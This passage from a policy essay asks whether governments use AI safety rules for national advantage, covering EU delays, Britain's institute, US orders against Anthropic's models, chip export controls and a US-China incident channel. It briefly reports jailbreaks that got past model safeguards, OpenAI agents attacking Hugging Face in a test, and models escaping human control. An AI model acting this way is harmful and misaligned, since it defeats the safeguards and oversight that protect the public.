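The case for delay was mostly about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe's technology rules were holding back its companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Another reason for delay was that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late.

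The companies had asked the EU to pause the duties on general-purpose models too, but the Commission refused. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

The EU thus delayed rules that would have burdened thousands of European businesses and kept rules that apply mainly to a few American companies, as the strategy view would predict. But the rules it kept are the ones that deal with catastrophes, and they also bind Mistral, which had asked for relief. If the EU had only wanted to protect its own industry, it could have postponed both sets of rules.

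Some of the Act's critics think it served industry from the start. ORF Middle East reports that ethicists who helped draft the guidelines behind it called it "ethics-washing", meant to calm the public and speed up AI adoption. Smuha similarly argued that regulation can help a country in the race, though she did not think this made the protection false.

### Britain's summit and its institute

Britain had less to sell than the United States and a smaller market than the EU. Istituto Affari Internazionali argues that smaller economies can still lead in AI by using other strengths, and Britain chose safety. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told a technology industry conference that he wanted to make the country the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and he was fairly open about hoping that companies would follow.

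The Bletchley Park summit that November also went beyond what national marketing required. Sunak invited China, although some members of his own party objected. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned the report that Bengio and colleagues now produce. Its 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

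Later hosts chose other themes for the summits. After a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India held an AI Impact Summit in 2026. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Their refusal is weak evidence that either had lost interest in catastrophic risks, because the declaration contained little about them. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

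Britain's most durable contribution is the AI Safety Institute, which it founded around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

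ORF Middle East took the new name as a sign that Britain was joining the United States in putting security ahead of safety. It defined safety as preventing unintended harm from an AI system and security as protecting systems from outside threats. By that definition, the institute has kept working on safety. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control. It also tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release, and its staff help run the secretariat for Bengio's report.

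The British government made a larger concession when it postponed a law on AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but once in office the party delayed the bill while it courted investment from those companies and tried to stay on good terms with Washington. Public research on safety attracts AI companies and costs them almost nothing, whereas a law might have driven some away. Funding the research while delaying the law is much what the strategy view predicts, though other countries also benefit from the research.

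### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's action plan

President Biden's officials maintained that the United States could pursue both safety and leadership in AI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), Biden's 2023 executive order was meant to put the country ahead in both "seizing the promise and managing the risks" of AI. A national security memorandum followed in October 2024. It directed the government to lead safe AI development, use AI to strengthen national security and promote global governance, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

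The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government had set up in the Commerce Department, the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It also told intelligence agencies to protect American developers from foreign spies. Its supporters saw no conflict between safety and national advantage, because they expected soldiers and officials to adopt AI faster if they could trust it. The administration never had to enforce a limit on an American developer, so it is unclear which of the two goals it would have put first.

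President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The safety institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still arranged voluntary tests of American models, but it also had to assess foreign AI and guard against what the department called burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

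That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. The difference is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but it is also useful for selling American ones. The center also compared the models' cost and performance, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence of American superiority.

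Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the aim of national advantage explicit. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, describes it as a plan to maintain US global leadership, accompanied by a programme to promote American AI abroad. A summary by another law firm, Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), lists export controls and national security screening among the plan's essential tools against foreign adversaries.

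The Trump administration revived safety reviews in 2026, and its wish to stay ahead affected how strict they were. Trump planned to sign an order on reviewing frontier models in May but cancelled the event. According to Fortune (2026), he said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and did not want to get in the way of that lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. After the industry pushed back, Trump signed an order in June that allowed 30 days and made participation voluntary.

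### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It directed Anthropic under export control law to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

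The letter did not explain the security concern. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

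The order has at least three possible explanations. Officials may have feared that hackers would use the models, wanted to keep a valuable technology from other countries, or wanted to punish Anthropic for the dispute over military uses of Claude. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected the last, and doubted that the model had seriously frightened the administration.

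The order's form fits the second explanation best. A foreign customer is not necessarily more dangerous than an American criminal, so a rule based on nationality is a poor way to stop hacking in general. But officials who cared only about hacking might have used the same law, because export control law gave the department a power it could use within hours, and no statute gave it a similar power to recall a dangerous model.

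On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations the government had vetted, a decision that punishment alone does not explain. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad.

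A government that cared only about selling American AI would not have taken that risk, so the two June decisions count against the simplest version of the strategy view. They fit a version in which national advantage includes military and intelligence power as well as sales, because a state may accept lower exports to keep the best hacking tools from its adversaries.

The department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) noted that the department had never explained the controls. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger, officials had overestimated the danger, or the two sides had struck a bargain.

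Critics from different political camps thought the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory approval. In August the government reportedly finished a framework for the programme but kept it secret, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a shadow policy of interventions in individual companies.

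Secrecy also weakens the programme as a means of national influence, because other countries can't copy a standard they haven't seen. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's institute could lose the early access that makes its tests useful, and the United States would have less help finding dangerous flaws.

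### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: the chipmaker Nvidia and the developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The accord commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, contains no penalties.

The administration later added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have hired auditors a month before there is a common standard to check against. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do most of the testing, already had safety teams and outside evaluators, so the accord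 requires more change from Nvidia and xAI.

Trump has set a clear limit on the programme in his own statements. In September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

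These remarks are more consistent than they appear, because Trump accepts precautions that reduce the American lead only a little and rejects those that might reduce it more. This is almost exactly the rule that the strategy view attributes to governments. The accord fits the rule because it lets every company move as fast as it likes. The administration would break the rule if it enforced an audit finding by holding back a leading American model while a Chinese rival was catching up.

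### China's proposals and its rules at home

China's leaders speak more favourably of global AI rules than Trump does. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, Trump opposed international regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

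China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai.

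These proposals would help a country in second place. Equal access would give China better chips, and a new organisation in Shanghai would give it influence over standards. A leading country has more to lose from common limits than one that is catching up. If China and the United States changed places, each might find the other's arguments more convincing.

China's domestic rules are a better test because they cost Chinese companies money. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its answers consistent with "core socialist values". If the AI could influence public opinion, they must also assess its security and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content. Chinese officials are therefore willing to burden their own developers while China competes with the United States.

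China's AI rules mainly protect political control and prevent familiar harms such as fraud. The 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a similar accident at a Chinese developer could involve a model that these rules do not cover. A national safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but companies do not have to follow it.

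In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

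The *Qiushi* essay is reasonable evidence that some of the party's leaders take the danger seriously. The party uses the journal mainly to tell its own officials what to think, and leaders who regarded the danger as a foreign exaggeration designed to hold China back would have little reason to teach it to the people who run Chinese industry. The essay could still be diplomacy, since it appeared in the month of the Shenzhen summit and supported China's case for global governance. A law requiring Alibaba or DeepSeek to test for loss of control, and to delay a model that failed, would be much stronger evidence.

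### Chip export controls

Controls on AI chips are the hardest case to judge, because the same restriction can be defended both as a safety measure and as a way to stay ahead. The United States first barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing military uses and human rights. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

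Supporters of chip controls argue on safety grounds that a longer lead gives a developer more time to delay a dangerous model. A developer with a three-month lead can delay for only three months before a rival catches up, but if controls extend the lead to nine months, it can delay for nine. Supporters also argue that controls keep computing power away from a rival's weapons programmes, and that because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, a government that controls their supply has something to offer in negotiations over a joint limit.

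Each step has a weakness. A longer lead improves safety only if developers use it for safety work, and so far the leading American companies have mostly used theirs to go faster, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest. Controls may make a rival more hostile, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity between teams leads them all to take fewer precautions. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American officials could not withhold or count.

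Chip export controls do little about models that already exist. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can help only if they target the right chokepoints.

The history of the controls helps to show what officials wanted from them.

| Date | US decision |
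|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| April 2025 | Also restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| August 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the much stronger H200 in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |

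If officials believed that these chips brought a catastrophe closer, a quarter of the sale price would be poor compensation. Supporters of the sales also argued from national advantage, saying that China would otherwise build its own industry faster and that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. One would expect a policy designed mainly for safety to offer Chinese developers more chips in return for safer practices, but none of these decisions did.

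Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the current policy with two arguments, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about that gap, the controls will remain effective for some time, but otherwise they will have sped up the Chinese chip industry they were supposed to hold back.

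American AI companies' positions on chip export controls largely match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has lobbied against the controls. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, has been among their strongest supporters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced controls could determine whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

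The controls help Anthropic by slowing the developers that make the cheapest substitutes for its models, and they may also help by leaving more chips for American buyers. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft backed the idea and Nvidia opposed it. A company that expected to run short of computing power would have wanted such a law even if it did not fear Chinese AI.

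In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and told the *Financial Times* that it would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its willingness to lose that money suggests that its concern about China is sincere. The decision is weaker evidence that the concern is about safety, because it also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's outputs, and a company can sincerely want its own country to win.

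### An incident channel between rivals

The United States and China have nevertheless started to cooperate. They held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

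The US and Chinese governments published almost the same text about their new AI safety channel, agreeing on the substance but not on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "communication channel for SI incidents" and China's State Council on one "for AI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the working-level contacts. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

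In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition". The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the improved relations between the two countries.

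This cooperation is evidence that rivals can recognise a shared danger. The strongest form of the strategy view, in which governments use safety only as a weapon, doesn't predict it. But neither country has given up much. A country loses little by warning the other about an escaped model, and both armies can say that a person takes part in a decision and not let anyone check. In Gan's model, sharing safety methods can reduce danger even if nobody slows down, so the exchange of testing methods might be the most valuable part of the cooperation.

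The U.S.-China channel for AI alerts is still mostly a promise. Public statements do not say how serious an incident has to be, who will staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hardest alert to send would concern a secret model that had escaped from its developer, because the rival would learn from the warning how advanced the model was. The government sending it would have to quickly give up some of its advantage to protect people in both countries.
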